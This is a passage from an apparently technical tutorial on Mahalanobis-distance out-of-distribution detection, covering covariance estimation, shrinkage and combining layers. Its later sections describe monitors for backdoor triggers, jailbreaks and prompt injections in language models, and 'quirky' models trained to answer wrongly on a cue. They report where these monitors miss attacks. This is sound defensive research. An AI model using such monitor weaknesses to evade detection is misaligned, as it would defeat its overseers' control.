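D²(x) = ((x₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)² + … + ((x_N − μ_N)/σ_N)².

With a diagonal covariance matrix, the Mahalanobis distance needs only the means and standard deviations that the Gaussian monitor already stores. Unlike a vote count, it reflects how far an activation lies outside its range. But it gives both images in the example the same squared distance, 4.5, so it misses the broken correlation.

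As with vote counts, correlation between neurons makes the diagonal scores of normal inputs more variable. The mean score of normal inputs is N in both versions. For 40 Gaussian neurons, the standard deviation of the full version is 8.9. If every pair of neurons has a correlation of 0.43, the standard deviation of the diagonal version is 25.6, so its threshold has to be much higher.

The full distance isn't always more sensitive, though. The image at (2.2, 2.2) has a squared diagonal distance of 9.7, well above the value of about 7.4 that 5% of normal images exceed. It passes the test with the full distance because normal images vary a lot in the same direction.

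### One mean per class, one shared covariance matrix

The best-known detector of this kind comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. In its plain form it works as follows:

1. Run the labelled training images through the network and record the feature vectors of the last hidden layer.
2. Average the feature vectors of each class to get a mean μ_c for every class c.
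3. Subtract from each feature vector the mean of its class, and calculate a single covariance matrix from all the differences.
4. For a new image, calculate the squared distance to every class mean and take the smallest as the score.

The Gaussian monitor compares an image with the class that the network predicts, whereas this method compares it with the nearest class, which may be different. For the digit network with its 40-neuron layer and six classes, the detector stores 240 means and the 820 distinct entries of the shared covariance matrix. A separate matrix for each class would need 4,920 entries.

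The matrix grows with the square of the number of neurons, and for 10,000 neurons it has 50 million distinct entries. *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (2022) reports that estimating a matrix of about this size took at most a few minutes on a desktop processor, but that the time rose abruptly for larger ones. Convolutional layers can have far more than 10,000 neurons, so Lee and colleagues first average each filter's outputs over all positions in the image.

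### Does a softmax classifier imply Gaussian features?

Lee and colleagues justify the method by linking Gaussian features to the softmax step. Suppose that the feature vectors of class c follow a Gaussian with mean μ_c, that all classes share the covariance matrix Σ, and that class c makes up a share β_c of the data. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class c given a feature vector x is proportional to

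β_c exp(−½ (x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c)).

Multiplying out the exponent gives three terms: −½ xᵀΣ⁻¹x, μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹x and −½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c. The first is the same for every class, so it cancels when we divide by the sum over all classes. The result is

P(c | x) = exp(w_cᵀx + b_c) / Σ_k exp(w_kᵀx + b_k),

with w_c = Σ⁻¹μ_c and b_c = log β_c − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c (the Σ_k in the denominator is a sum over classes, not a matrix). The output layer of a softmax classifier computes exactly this kind of formula. Lee and colleagues infer that the features of a trained classifier "might" follow Gaussians with a shared covariance matrix.

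The hedge is justified because the derivation works in only one direction. The same classifier can also be ideal for classes that aren't Gaussian. For example, a single neuron might have Gaussian activations around −1 for one class and around 1 for another, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the two classes are equally common, the probability of the second class at activation x is 1 / (1 + e^(−2x)). The ideal classifier would be the same if all activations between −3 and 3 were equally common and the classes followed the same formula, but the second class would no longer have a bell curve. Its density would rise around zero and then stay almost flat up to 3. An activation of 3 would be slightly more common in that class than an activation of 1, whereas under the Gaussian it is only 14% as common.

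In general, a softmax output describes how likely the classes are relative to each other at x, and the same output can occur under any overall distribution of x. Out-of-distribution detection depends on how common x is overall, and that information was in the term that cancelled.

Lee and colleagues also offer experimental support: assigning each test image to the class with the nearest mean matched the softmax classifier's accuracy on three datasets. This shows that the method places the boundaries between classes sensibly, but it provides little information about the density within a class.

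There is also evidence against the shared covariance matrix. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, call the assumption implausible. The output layer separates classes mainly by the direction of the feature vector, so each class tends to stretch outward from the origin along its own line, and one ellipse can't fit them all. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, compared the covariance matrices of the 1,000 ImageNet classes pair by pair. The matrices differed more than they would if all classes had the same Gaussian spread and only sampling error separated them. Some classes varied more than average on nearly all features. (Heavy-tailed features could account for part of the excess, since the comparison assumes Gaussian data.)

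### Where the detection comes from

If the assumptions are wrong, the method's success needs another explanation. Kamoi and Kobayashi looked for one in the 512 final features of a network trained on CIFAR-10. They split the principal components of these features into the nine with the most variance and the remaining 503. A simple classifier that used only the first nine was right 94.1% of the time, as accurate as one that used all 512. With only the other 503, it was right 20.5% of the time, not much better than the 10% expected from guessing.

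Out-of-distribution detection, by contrast, depended mainly on the low-variance components. The OOD images came from SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.9405 with only the 503 low-variance components, slightly higher than the 0.9392 it had with all 512. The Euclidean distance, which the high-variance components dominate, had an AUROC of 0.893. Replacing the class means with one overall mean left the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC with all 512 components at 0.9392. In this experiment, at least, the Mahalanobis distance worked because SVHN images differed from normal images in directions in which normal images hardly vary, and the class-by-class Gaussians contributed nothing.

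*SSD* (2021) reports a similar pattern with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, as the OOD data. The directions with the most variance separated the two datasets least. But *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) found that the pattern varies widely among vision transformers, a newer type of image network. One did best with mainly the low-variance directions, while some others came close to their best results with only a few high-variance ones.

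### The 2018 results and where the method stands now

The experiment that made the method well known used a network trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN images as the OOD inputs. Lee and colleagues added two refinements to the plain distance. One is to change every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that reduces the distance to the nearest class, and then measure the distance again. This helps if normal images move closer than OOD images do. The other is to combine the distances from several layers in a weighted sum. Here are their results, with the confidence-based method of Liang and colleagues for comparison:

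| Score | OOD images detected at 5% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 32.5% | 0.899 |
| Liang and colleagues' method | 86.6% | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last hidden layer | 54.5% | 0.939 |
| … with changed pixels | 92.3% | 0.983 |
| … with several layers | 91.5% | 0.984 |
| … with both | 96.4% | 0.991 |

The plain distance beat softmax confidence but did much worse than the method of Liang and colleagues. The refinements account for most of the 96.4%, and Lee and colleagues tuned them on 1,000 normal images and 1,000 images from SVHN itself. When they instead tuned without SVHN images, using normal images altered to fool the network, the detection rate was 75.8%. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the same change lowered the detection rate from 91.9% to 41.9%. The lower figures better indicate what an engineer could expect on an unforeseen kind of input.

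These results are now mainly of historical interest. Linderman and colleagues tested the plain distance on OpenOOD, a public benchmark that separates near and far OOD images. Their AUROC figures are below. The CIFAR networks are small convolutional ones, and the ImageNet network is a vision transformer:

| Training data | Confidence, near | Mahalanobis, near | Confidence, far | Mahalanobis, far |
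|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.884 | 0.854 | 0.918 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 | 0.589 | 0.789 | 0.693 |
| ImageNet | 0.758 | 0.790 | 0.863 | 0.926 |

On CIFAR-100, the plain distance was only a little better than guessing for near OOD images, and softmax confidence did much better. On ImageNet, the distance did better than confidence. Janiak and colleagues also found this on 12 transformers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. At a 5% false alarm rate, the plain distance missed an average of 37.2% of OOD images, compared with 52.7% for confidence. The distance's average miss rate for a single transformer ranged from 25.3% to 45.7%.

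Adjusted versions of the Mahalanobis distance do somewhat better. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores. A version that first scales every feature vector to the same length came first in 34% of the ImageNet comparisons, against 6% for the plain distance. The Mahalanobis distance is still a sensible baseline for a large transformer, but its miss rate of more than a third is far higher than the 3.6% that the 2018 headline figure implies.

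### Too few samples for the matrix

All of this assumes that the engineer knows the covariance matrix, but in practice they have to estimate it from samples. The first difficulty is that the estimated matrix may have no inverse. Ten feature vectors differ from their mean in at most nine independent directions. In every other direction the estimated variance is zero, and the distance formula divides by that variance. For N neurons, the estimated matrix therefore has an inverse only if there are more than N samples, or at least N plus the number of classes if each class has its own mean.

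Having just enough samples is not sufficient. Suppose a layer has 200 independent Gaussian neurons that all have a variance of 1, and we estimate the matrix from 400 normal inputs. The true variance is 1 in every direction, but the estimated variances range from about 0.09 to 2.9. Dividing by 0.09 instead of 1 multiplies any deviation in that direction, including ordinary noise, by more than 11. For Gaussian data and n samples, the average squared distance of a new normal input is

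N × (n − 1)/(n − N − 2) × (1 + 1/n).

With n = 400 and N = 200 this is 404, about twice the correct value of 200. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 2,200 samples, or 11 per neuron.

The samples used for the estimate look much closer than that, with an average squared distance of 199.5, because the matrix was fitted to their particular noise. None of them can exceed 398, which is less than the average for new normal inputs. Setting the threshold so that 5% of these samples exceed it would put it at about 223, and practically every new normal input would raise an alarm.

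Setting the threshold on a separate calibration set avoids this problem, because the distances of those inputs are inflated too. But it can't restore the lost sensitivity. The squared distances of normal inputs have a standard deviation of 20 (10% of their mean) with the true covariance matrix and about 58 (14%) with the estimated one, so an unfamiliar input has to be farther away to stand out.

The best argument for a shared covariance matrix is that separate matrices take more samples to estimate. Linderman and colleagues tried a separate matrix for each class in a related Bayesian method. On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images per class and 512 features, this raised the AUROC for near OOD images from 0.898 to 0.906. On ImageNet, with about 1,300 images per class and 768 features, it cut the AUROC from 0.793 to 0.707, even though the model pulls the separate matrices towards a common one.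 The classes don't have equal covariance in either dataset, but on ImageNet, assuming they do caused less error than estimating 1,000 large matrices.

### Shrinkage

The usual remedy is shrinkage, which replaces the estimated matrix S with a weighted average of S and a simpler matrix:

S_shrunk = (1 − α) S + α v I.

Here v is the average variance of the neurons, I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), and α is between 0 and 1. Shrinkage leaves the principal directions unchanged and moves each variance towards v. With v = 1 and α = 0.1, a variance of 0 becomes 0.1, so the inverse exists, and 0.09 becomes 0.18, which halves the exaggeration. In 2004, Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf published a formula for estimating, from the data, the α that minimizes the expected squared error between the shrunken matrix and the true one. A simpler variant, which *OOD-RL-Bench*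 (2026) uses when the matrix is hard to invert, adds a small constant to the diagonal.

In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) isolated the effect of covariance estimation. They trained a language model to recognise what users want from a voice assistant, with only five examples of each type of request, and used the Mahalanobis distance to detect requests of other types. When they estimated the covariance matrix of the 768-dimensional feature vectors from the 60 training examples, the AUROC was 0.850. When they kept the same network but estimated the matrix from about 30,000 examples, the AUROC was 0.989, so the features were already good enough to detect the other types of request.

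Most of the improvement came with the first 400 examples used to estimate the matrix. This is surprising, because a 768 × 768 matrix estimated from so few examples has no inverse. Talur and colleagues used a pseudoinverse, which ignores the directions with no estimated variance. Presumably the 400 examples already covered most of the directions that matter.

They then compared the estimators using only the few examples available. The table gives the AUROC for 60 samples and, on a different dataset with 150 types of request, for 1,500:

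| Covariance matrix | 60 samples | 1,500 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.851 | 0.961 |
| Diagonal | 0.939 | 0.957 |
| Shrinkage, α = 0.1 | 0.944 | 0.961 |
| Ledoit–Wolf | 0.943 | 0.960 |

With 60 samples, the diagonal covariance matrix, which ignores correlations, worked much better than the unadjusted matrix, which estimated them badly. Shrinkage worked only slightly better than the diagonal matrix. With 1,500 samples, about two per feature, the unadjusted matrix worked about as well as shrinkage, and the diagonal matrix worked slightly worse.

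*ReMaD* proposes a more drastic remedy: dropping the directions with the least variance before inverting the matrix, because the inversion magnifies their noise. This seems to conflict with the CIFAR-10 experiment, in which those directions provided nearly all the detection. The number of samples may explain the difference. With 50,000 images for 512 features, as in CIFAR-10, even small variances can be estimated well, so a deviation in a low-variance direction is informative. With 60 samples, such a deviation is mostly noise. An engineer should therefore check the number of samples per neuron before dropping directions.

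*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) notes that shrinkage has limits when the signal lies in the high-variance directions. For example, the distance discounts the image at (2.2, 2.2) because normal images also vary in that direction, so the test would accept it even with a perfect estimate of the matrix.

### Evidence from the hidden states of language models

Large language models have thousands of activations per layer, so estimation matters even more for them. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) tried to tell true answers from false ones using about 4,000 activations from one layer, across three models and three sets of labelled examples. Projecting the activations onto the line between the two group means gave an average AUROC of 0.834. A method that also corrects for the covariance, with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, reached 0.920. The best simple classifier,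 a logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights, reached 0.952. The covariance correction closed 73% of the gap between the projection and this classifier.

The method that scored 0.834 ignores covariance, so the rise to 0.920 shows that the covariance contains useful information and that a shrunken estimate can recover it. This doesn't quite support the paper's conclusion that the gap mostly reflects the difficulty of estimating the covariance matrix. Measuring that difficulty would require running the same method without shrinkage. Whitening the activations before the logistic regression cut its AUROC from 0.952 to 0.790, which is a more direct sign that estimation is difficult. Lee, Seo and Lim attribute the drop to amplified noise. Their smallest dataset has 4,135 examples, barely more than the number of activations.

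This task was also easier than OOD detection. The classifier had labelled examples of both groups and could learn which direction separates them, while an OOD detector has only normal data and must check every direction for deviations. The result is a good reason to use shrinkage on hidden states of this size, but it doesn't show that a Mahalanobis distance with shrinkage can detect unfamiliar inputs from those states.

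### Leave-one-out scoring

Shrinkage improves the matrix, but the samples used to estimate it still look too close. Leave-one-out scoring corrects this by removing each sample in turn, estimating the mean and the matrix from the others, and measuring the distance of the removed sample. This sounds expensive, but with a single mean and no shrinkage there is an exact shortcut. If D² is the ordinary squared distance of a sample, with the matrix calculated by dividing by n − 1, the leave-one-out value is

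n²(n − 2) D² / ((n − 1) [(n − 1)² − n D²]).

One matrix inversion is therefore enough for all n samples. In the example with 400 samples and 200 neurons, a typical squared distance of 199.5 becomes 401, close to the average of 404 for new inputs. The formula preserves the order of the samples' distances but changes their scale, so they can be compared with the distances of new inputs. An engineer can then choose a threshold without setting aside any data.

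The correction assumes that the samples are independent. If they are consecutive frames of a video, removing one leaves its near-duplicates in the estimate, and the distance is still too small. The correction also does not remove any difference between the network's activations for its training images and for new ones. When there is enough data, it is safer to use a calibration set that was not used to train the network or estimate the matrix.

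## Combining the evidence of several layers

An engineer can apply a range test or a Mahalanobis distance to any layer of a network, but an unfamiliar input that stands out in one layer may look ordinary in another. Nobody knows in advance which layer will show the difference, so many detectors monitor several layers and combine the results.

### Why layers differ

A network computes each layer from the one before it, so two images with identical activations across a whole layer also have identical activations in every later layer. Later layers therefore cannot recover information about the input that an earlier layer has lost. Early layers keep the most detail, such as noise, texture and colour, while late layers mainly keep what is relevant to the task, because the network is trained only to give the right answer.

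An out-of-distribution input may stand out more in an early layer or in a late one, since a distance measures a deviation relative to normal variation. If a network was trained on the digits 0 to 5, a 7 may cause ordinary activations in an early layer that responds to strokes, because its strokes also occur in those digits. A later layer that combines strokes into digits may respond in a way that no training digit causes. The noise in a noisy 3, however, can be obvious in the early layers, and the late layers may filter it out.

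*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) reports both patterns in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The detector worked best in the final layer for photographs of new classes, which came from the NINCO dataset. It worked better in earlier layers for close-ups of textures and artificially damaged ImageNet photographs.

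Language models show something similar. *How is BERT surprised?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) fitted a Gaussian to the activations of each layer in three models, using 1,000 ordinary English sentences. In the lower layers, the words far from the mean were mostly rare words. In RoBERTa, the most accurate of the three, grammatical errors ("the boy eat the sandwich") stood out at earlier layers than clashes of meaning ("the house eats the sandwich"). Sentences that were merely implausible ("the customer served the waitress") didn't stand out at any intermediate layer, although the model's word predictions identified them about as well as the other errors. The best layer for recognising unacceptable sentences was the 9th of 12 in BERT, the 11th in RoBERTa and the 6th in XLNet.

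### Choosing layers in the digit network

Hashemi and colleagues tested the choice of layer with the Gaussian monitor on MNIST. Layers 5 to 8 are presumably the fully connected layers with 320, 160, 80 and 40 neurons. As before, a low vote count in any monitored layer raised an alarm, and the false-alarm figures are shares of all flagged images:

| Layers monitored | Normal images among those flagged | Detection rate |
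|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.7% | 44.6% |
| 6 | 5.3% | 69.2% |
| 7 | 5.4% | 73.0% |
| 8 | 6.4% | 73.5% |
| 5 and 6 | 8.3% | 70.3% |
| 6 and 7 | 6.5% | 77.0% |
| 7 and 8 | 6.8% | 76.4% |
| 6, 7 and 8 | 7.5% | 79.5% |
| 5, 6, 7 and 8 | 9.8% | 80.0% |

The later layers did better, as one would expect when the OOD images are new digits. Adding layer 5 to the other three raised the detection rate by only half a percentage point and increased the share of false alarms from 7.5% to 9.8%.

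Part of the gain from combining layers may come from raising more alarms. For every 100 OOD images, layer 8 alone produced 73.5 correct alarms and about 5.0 false ones, while all four layers together produced 80.0 and 8.7. A lower threshold on layer 8 would also have increased both kinds of alarm. Hashemi and colleagues suggest using few layers if the monitor has to be light, or giving later layers more weight.

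### When any layer can raise the alarm

The rule "flag the input if any layer flags it" produces more false alarms as the number of layers grows. Suppose a language model has 32 layers and each layer's test has a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the tests were independent, a normal input would pass all of them with probability 0.95³² ≈ 0.19, so the monitor would flag about 81% of normal inputs.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Each of the 32 layers then gets a rate of 5% / 32 = 0.16%. The chance that at least one test raises a false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the overall false-alarm rate is at most 5%, however the layers are related.

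Layer scores are usually correlated, because each layer builds on the last. Correlated layers tend to raise false alarms on the same inputs, which lowers the total. The table gives the share of normal inputs flagged by at least one of 32 layers if the scores are Gaussian and every pair has the same correlation:

| Correlation between layer scores | 5% per layer | 0.16% per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 4.9% |
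| 0.5 | 41% | 3.1% |
| 0.9 | 15% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 5% | 0.16% |

With strongly correlated layers, the correction is therefore much stricter than necessary, and the detector misses more OOD inputs as a result. Suppose an OOD input raises one layer's score by three standard deviations. That layer flags such inputs 91% of the time at a 5% rate, but only 52% of the time at a 0.16% rate.

The correction also needs more normal data. With 200 calibration inputs, the strictest threshold we can set from the data is the highest of the 200 scores, which a new normal input exceeds with probability 1/201, or 0.5%. With 32 independent layers, 15% of normal inputs would still cause a false alarm in at least one layer. Reaching 0.16% per layer takes at least 639 calibration inputs.

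A simpler way to allow for correlation is to convert each layer's score into a z-score and keep only the largest of the 32. A single threshold on this maximum, set so that 5% of calibration inputs exceed it, accounts for whatever correlation the layers have. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) uses this score for networks that learn to model their training data. It advises against adding raw layer scores because their scales differ.

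Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, developed a rule that also responds when several layers are moderately unusual. It converts each layer's score into a p-value, which is roughly the share of calibration inputs with a score at least as high. It then sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest and flags the input if, for some i, the i-th smallest is at most

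iα / (K × C), with C = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K).

Here α is the target false-alarm rate, and ε is a small margin for the limited size of the calibration set. With five layers and a target of 10%, ignoring the margin, the rule flags an input if at least one p-value is below 0.9%, at least two are below 1.8%, and so on up to all five below 4.4%. The Bonferroni correction would flag it if any p-value were below 2%. The factor C makes the rule valid for any kind of correlation between the p-values. If the calibration set is large enough, the false-alarm rate also stays below α with high probability for the engineer's particular calibration set, not just on average over all possible sets.

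### Adding up scores or measuring a second distance

Another option is to add the layer scores, with or without weights. A sum can detect a small change that appears in every layer, but it dilutes a change in only one. Magesh and colleagues give an example in which the sum fails completely because an OOD input raises one score by 1 and lowers another by 1, leaving the total unchanged.

Weighting the layers could reduce the dilution, but it requires a way to choose the weights. The 2018 detector of Lee and colleagues learns them from examples of OOD images, which an OOD test is supposed to work without. That detector did much worse when tuned without such images.

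A third approach treats the layer scores as a feature vector with one entry per layer and calculates a Mahalanobis distance from it. This second distance needs only normal data. It also uses the correlations between layers, so it can flag an input whose layer scores are individually acceptable but unusual in combination.

The following calculation compares the three approaches for 32 independent Gaussian layer scores, with about 5% false alarms overall:

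| Rule | Detection if one layer's score rises by 3 standard deviations | Detection if every score rises by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any layer flags, with Bonferroni | 54% | 20% |
| Unweighted sum | 13% | 88% |
| Second distance | 28% | 25% |

The second distance is never the best here, but it doesn't fail badly in either case. If every pair of layer scores instead has a correlation of 0.5, the second distance detects the single raised layer 58% of the time, because normal inputs seldom raise one layer's score alone. But it detects a rise in every layer only 6% of the time. Normal inputs often raise all the scores together, so the distance discounts that direction, just as it discounted the image at (2.2, 2.2) in the two-neuron example.

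### Do more layers help in practice?

Magesh and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis distance of the last hidden layer with their combination of four or five layers, using two networks trained on CIFAR-10. They allowed both methods 10% false alarms, so the test is fairer than the one on MNIST. The combination detected more OOD images in all eight comparisons. The gain ranged from 0.2 to 12.4 percentage points, and in one case the detection rate rose from 85.5% to 96.9%. In one of the networks, layers 2, 3 and 5 were useful for three of the OOD datasets but not for the house numbers of SVHN, which layer 4 detected better. A layer chosen because it worked best on one of these datasets could therefore have been a poor choice for another.

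Other results are more mixed. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) found that replacing the last layer with a single intermediate one improved detection only slightly and inconsistently at best. *Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) reports that combining layers improved the AUROC by 4.41% in the best case. In *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026), adding more layers kept improving detection for one medical image model but eventually made it worse for another.

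The benefit also depends on the score. Karmacharya and colleagues convert each layer's activations into a long list of features, of which only a few are active for any image. They compare these features with the average for the predicted class and average the similarity over the layers. Using several layers instead of only the last one improved the AUROC on every dataset they tried. Using several layers also helped a method based on the nearest training images, but it sometimes worsened results with the relative Mahalanobis distance, a variant that subtracts the distance to the overall mean from the distance to the nearest class.

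With class means, each layer has one distance for every class, so the scores must be combined across classes as well as layers. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) tried pooling the scores of all layers and classes, and the average AUROC was only 0.55. Combining the layers separately for each class and then taking the smallest result usually worked better. This makes sense because even a normal input is far from every class but its own, so most of the pooled scores carry little information.

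Another option is to join the feature vectors of two layers and calculate one distance for the combined vector. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, did this with an early and a late layer, and credits it with raising the average AUROC from 0.927 to 0.948. This is weak evidence for joining layers, because the variant that scored 0.948 also left out a training step designed to make each class more compact. With that step, the two-layer version scored 0.937, a gain of 0.01, which is about the size of the variation between training runs. The final score also came from a small network trained on SVHN images, which were part of the test.

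### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) uses a second distance to monitor language models for backdoor triggers, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone trained into the model, a jailbreak is a prompt worded to get round the model's safety training, and a prompt injection is an instruction planted in a document that the model has to process. The monitor learns only from 200 clean prompts and flags whatever differs from them.

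For Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers with 4,096 activations each, the method works as follows:

1. Run a clean prompt through the model and record the activations at its last token (a word or part of a word) in every layer.
2. Subtract each layer's activations from those of the next. This gives 32 vectors of differences, which describe how the model's internal state changes from layer to layer.
3. Repeat this for all 200 prompts and calculate the mean and standard deviation of each of the 4,096 differences in every vector.
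4. Calculate a diagonal Mahalanobis distance for each vector. These are the 32 layer scores of a prompt.
5. Standardise the layer scores and estimate their 32 × 32 covariance matrix with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.
6. Use this matrix to calculate the second distance, and set the threshold so that 10% of the clean prompts exceed it under leave-one-out scoring.

The design uses correlations only where there is enough data to estimate them. A full covariance matrix for a single layer would have 8.4 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate from 200 prompts. The matrix of layer scores has only 528 distinct entries, and there are about six prompts per layer score. Dividing by each dimension's standard deviation keeps the few transformer dimensions with extremely large values from dominating the layer scores. Checking a new prompt takes only one pass through the model, and the monitor decides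 before the model generates its first word.

Min and colleagues tested the method on four models, each with two kinds of backdoor behaviour and seven kinds of trigger, which gives 56 combinations. They also tried a monitor that used only the third layer from the end. The table shows the average share of attacks that still succeeded and the false-alarm rate. Figures in brackets leave out one combination for that model:

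| Model | Attacks that succeeded, all layers | False alarms, all layers | Attacks that succeeded, one layer | False alarms, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.4% (4.2%) | 12.5% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 15.2% | 14.2% | 13.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 14.8% | 0.1% | 11.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.8% (1.3%) | 15.6% | 8.2% | 10.7% |

Min and colleagues excluded two backdoored models from their headline averages, one based on Llama-3 and one on Qwen2.5-14B. In both, about 77% of attacks got past the monitor. These models already gave backdoor-like answers to clean prompts, so the clean and triggered prompts produced nearly the same activations. The best single layer separated them with an AUROC of only 0.67. The explanation is convincing, but someone who downloads a model can't tell in advance whether it has this problem, so the averages that include the two models are more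 realistic for them.

Monitoring all layers greatly improved detection on Qwen2.5-7B, where the signal was often in the middle of the network. For one trigger, 70% of attacks got past the single-layer monitor, but none got past the full monitor, which uses every layer. On the other models the two monitors performed similarly, and the full monitor raised more false alarms, which accounts for some of its detections. The full monitor also showed the dilution predicted by the calculation above. For one trigger on Llama-3, it missed 30% of attacks, while the single-layer monitor missed 0.5%. The main reason to monitor all layers is to avoid the worst failures when nobody knows where the signal will be.

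Learned weights might reduce the dilution. Min and colleagues trained classifiers on the layer scores of Llama-3, each time holding back one kind of attack for testing. The best classifier cut the share of successful attacks from 9.4% to 5.6%. The gain is moderate, and the method requires examples of other attacks.

### Why the false-alarm rate missed its target

The false-alarm rate averaged between 12% and 16% on every model, although the target was 10%. Min and colleagues attribute this to chance variation in a sample of 200. Such variation is real: with 200 calibration prompts, the true rate behind a 10% threshold has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. But chance should put the rate below the target about as often as above it, and it was above 10% in 53 of the 56 combinations. (The combinations probably share many of their clean prompts, so they aren't 56 independent checks.)

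A bias in the method probably contributes. The leave-one-out step removes a prompt only when estimating the covariance matrix of the layer scores. The prompt still influences the means and standard deviations in step 3, which makes its layer scores slightly too small. For Gaussian differences and 200 prompts, the average squared layer score is about 2% higher for a new clean prompt than for the calibration prompts. This difference can matter because a layer's squared score adds up thousands of terms and may vary by only a few per cent, and because the bias affects all the layers at once. Repeating steps 3 to 6 without the removed prompt would correct the bias.

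### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Min and colleagues also applied the method to the four original models, which had no backdoors. It flagged 92–100% of jailbreaks that tell the model to play an AI without rules, 65.5–99% of those that end in a computer-generated string of gibberish, and 62–100% of those with a milder role-play. It also flagged 13–22% of clean prompts. The largest deviations were in the first few layers for the first two kinds of jailbreak, in the middle layers for prompt injections, and mostly in the second half of the layers for backdoors.

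In a control experiment without any jailbreak, the monitor still flagged 27% of the harmful requests on Llama-3 and 92% on Qwen2.5-14B. Most of the alarms on Qwen2.5-14B could therefore be responses to the subject of the request, which is rare in the clean prompts, rather than to the jailbreak. Because the method detects unfamiliar prompts, a harmless prompt on an unfamiliar subject might raise the same alarm.

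To detect prompt injections, the monitor has to be calibrated on clean prompts from the same kind of task. Calibration on general instructions didn't carry over to emails or questions about code, so Min and colleagues calibrated the monitor separately for each. It then flagged every injected text instruction on all four models, with a false alarm rate of 13–19%. Injected code was harder to detect among questions about code, where it is less out of place, and detection rates ranged from 43% on Llama-3 to 100% on Qwen2.5-14B.

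### "Quirky" language models

Other experiments test whether activations reveal that a model has switched to a different way of answering. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors if it contained Bob. In the addition task, for example, a model given a Bob prompt accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

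Mallen and colleagues used a simple classifier, called a probe, in each layer to estimate whether the statement in the prompt was true, and combined the probes' outputs into a vector with one entry per layer. They fitted a Gaussian to these vectors using only Alice's easy questions, then measured how well the Mahalanobis distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. Depending on the kind of probe, the average AUROC over 11 tasks was between 0.90 and 0.95.

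This result is hard to interpret because the name Bob never appeared in the trusted data, so the detector might have reacted to the unfamiliar name and not to the different way of answering. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested this by replacing Alice and Bob with 16 names each. The trusted data contained four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other twelve names of each type, so every name in the test was new to the detector. With Mistral 7B, detection often became much harder, and it became easier on only one task.

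Johnston and colleagues calculated the Mahalanobis distance from the full activations of each layer instead of from probe outputs. Averaged over tasks, the AUROC was 0.816 for Mistral 7B and 0.741 for Llama 3.1 8B. The averages hide a sharp division between tasks. These are the AUROC figures for Llama 3.1 on tasks where it had learned both ways of answering:

| Task | Average of the single layers | Layers combined |
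|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.925 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.907 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.936 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.867 | 0.964 |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.532 | 0.541 |
| Population of a city | 0.504 | 0.491 |

Combining layers made good detection nearly perfect on the arithmetic tasks, but it did not help on tasks where detection from single layers was close to chance. The population task is also flawed, because the correct answer was always yes for Alice's easy questions and always no for her hard ones, so even her own test questions differed greatly from the trusted data. The sentiment task is a clearer failure, because the name changed the model's answers considerably but the distance barely reflected the change.

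A different way of scoring the same activations would probably not have helped much. Across tasks and layers, the results of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those of a method that compares each input with its nearest neighbours. Both methods did well where the activations for the two types of name were far apart relative to their spread, and badly where they overlapped.

Even the perfect AUROC on arithmetic doesn't guarantee a usable alarm. Both groups in the test consisted of hard questions, but the trusted data contained only easy ones. Bob's questions could all score higher than Alice's hard questions, and those could score higher than her easy ones. A threshold set on the easy questions would then flag many correct answers. Mallen and colleagues, who also measured only the ranking, point out this difficulty in their own experiment.

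## Setting the threshold and reading the detection rates

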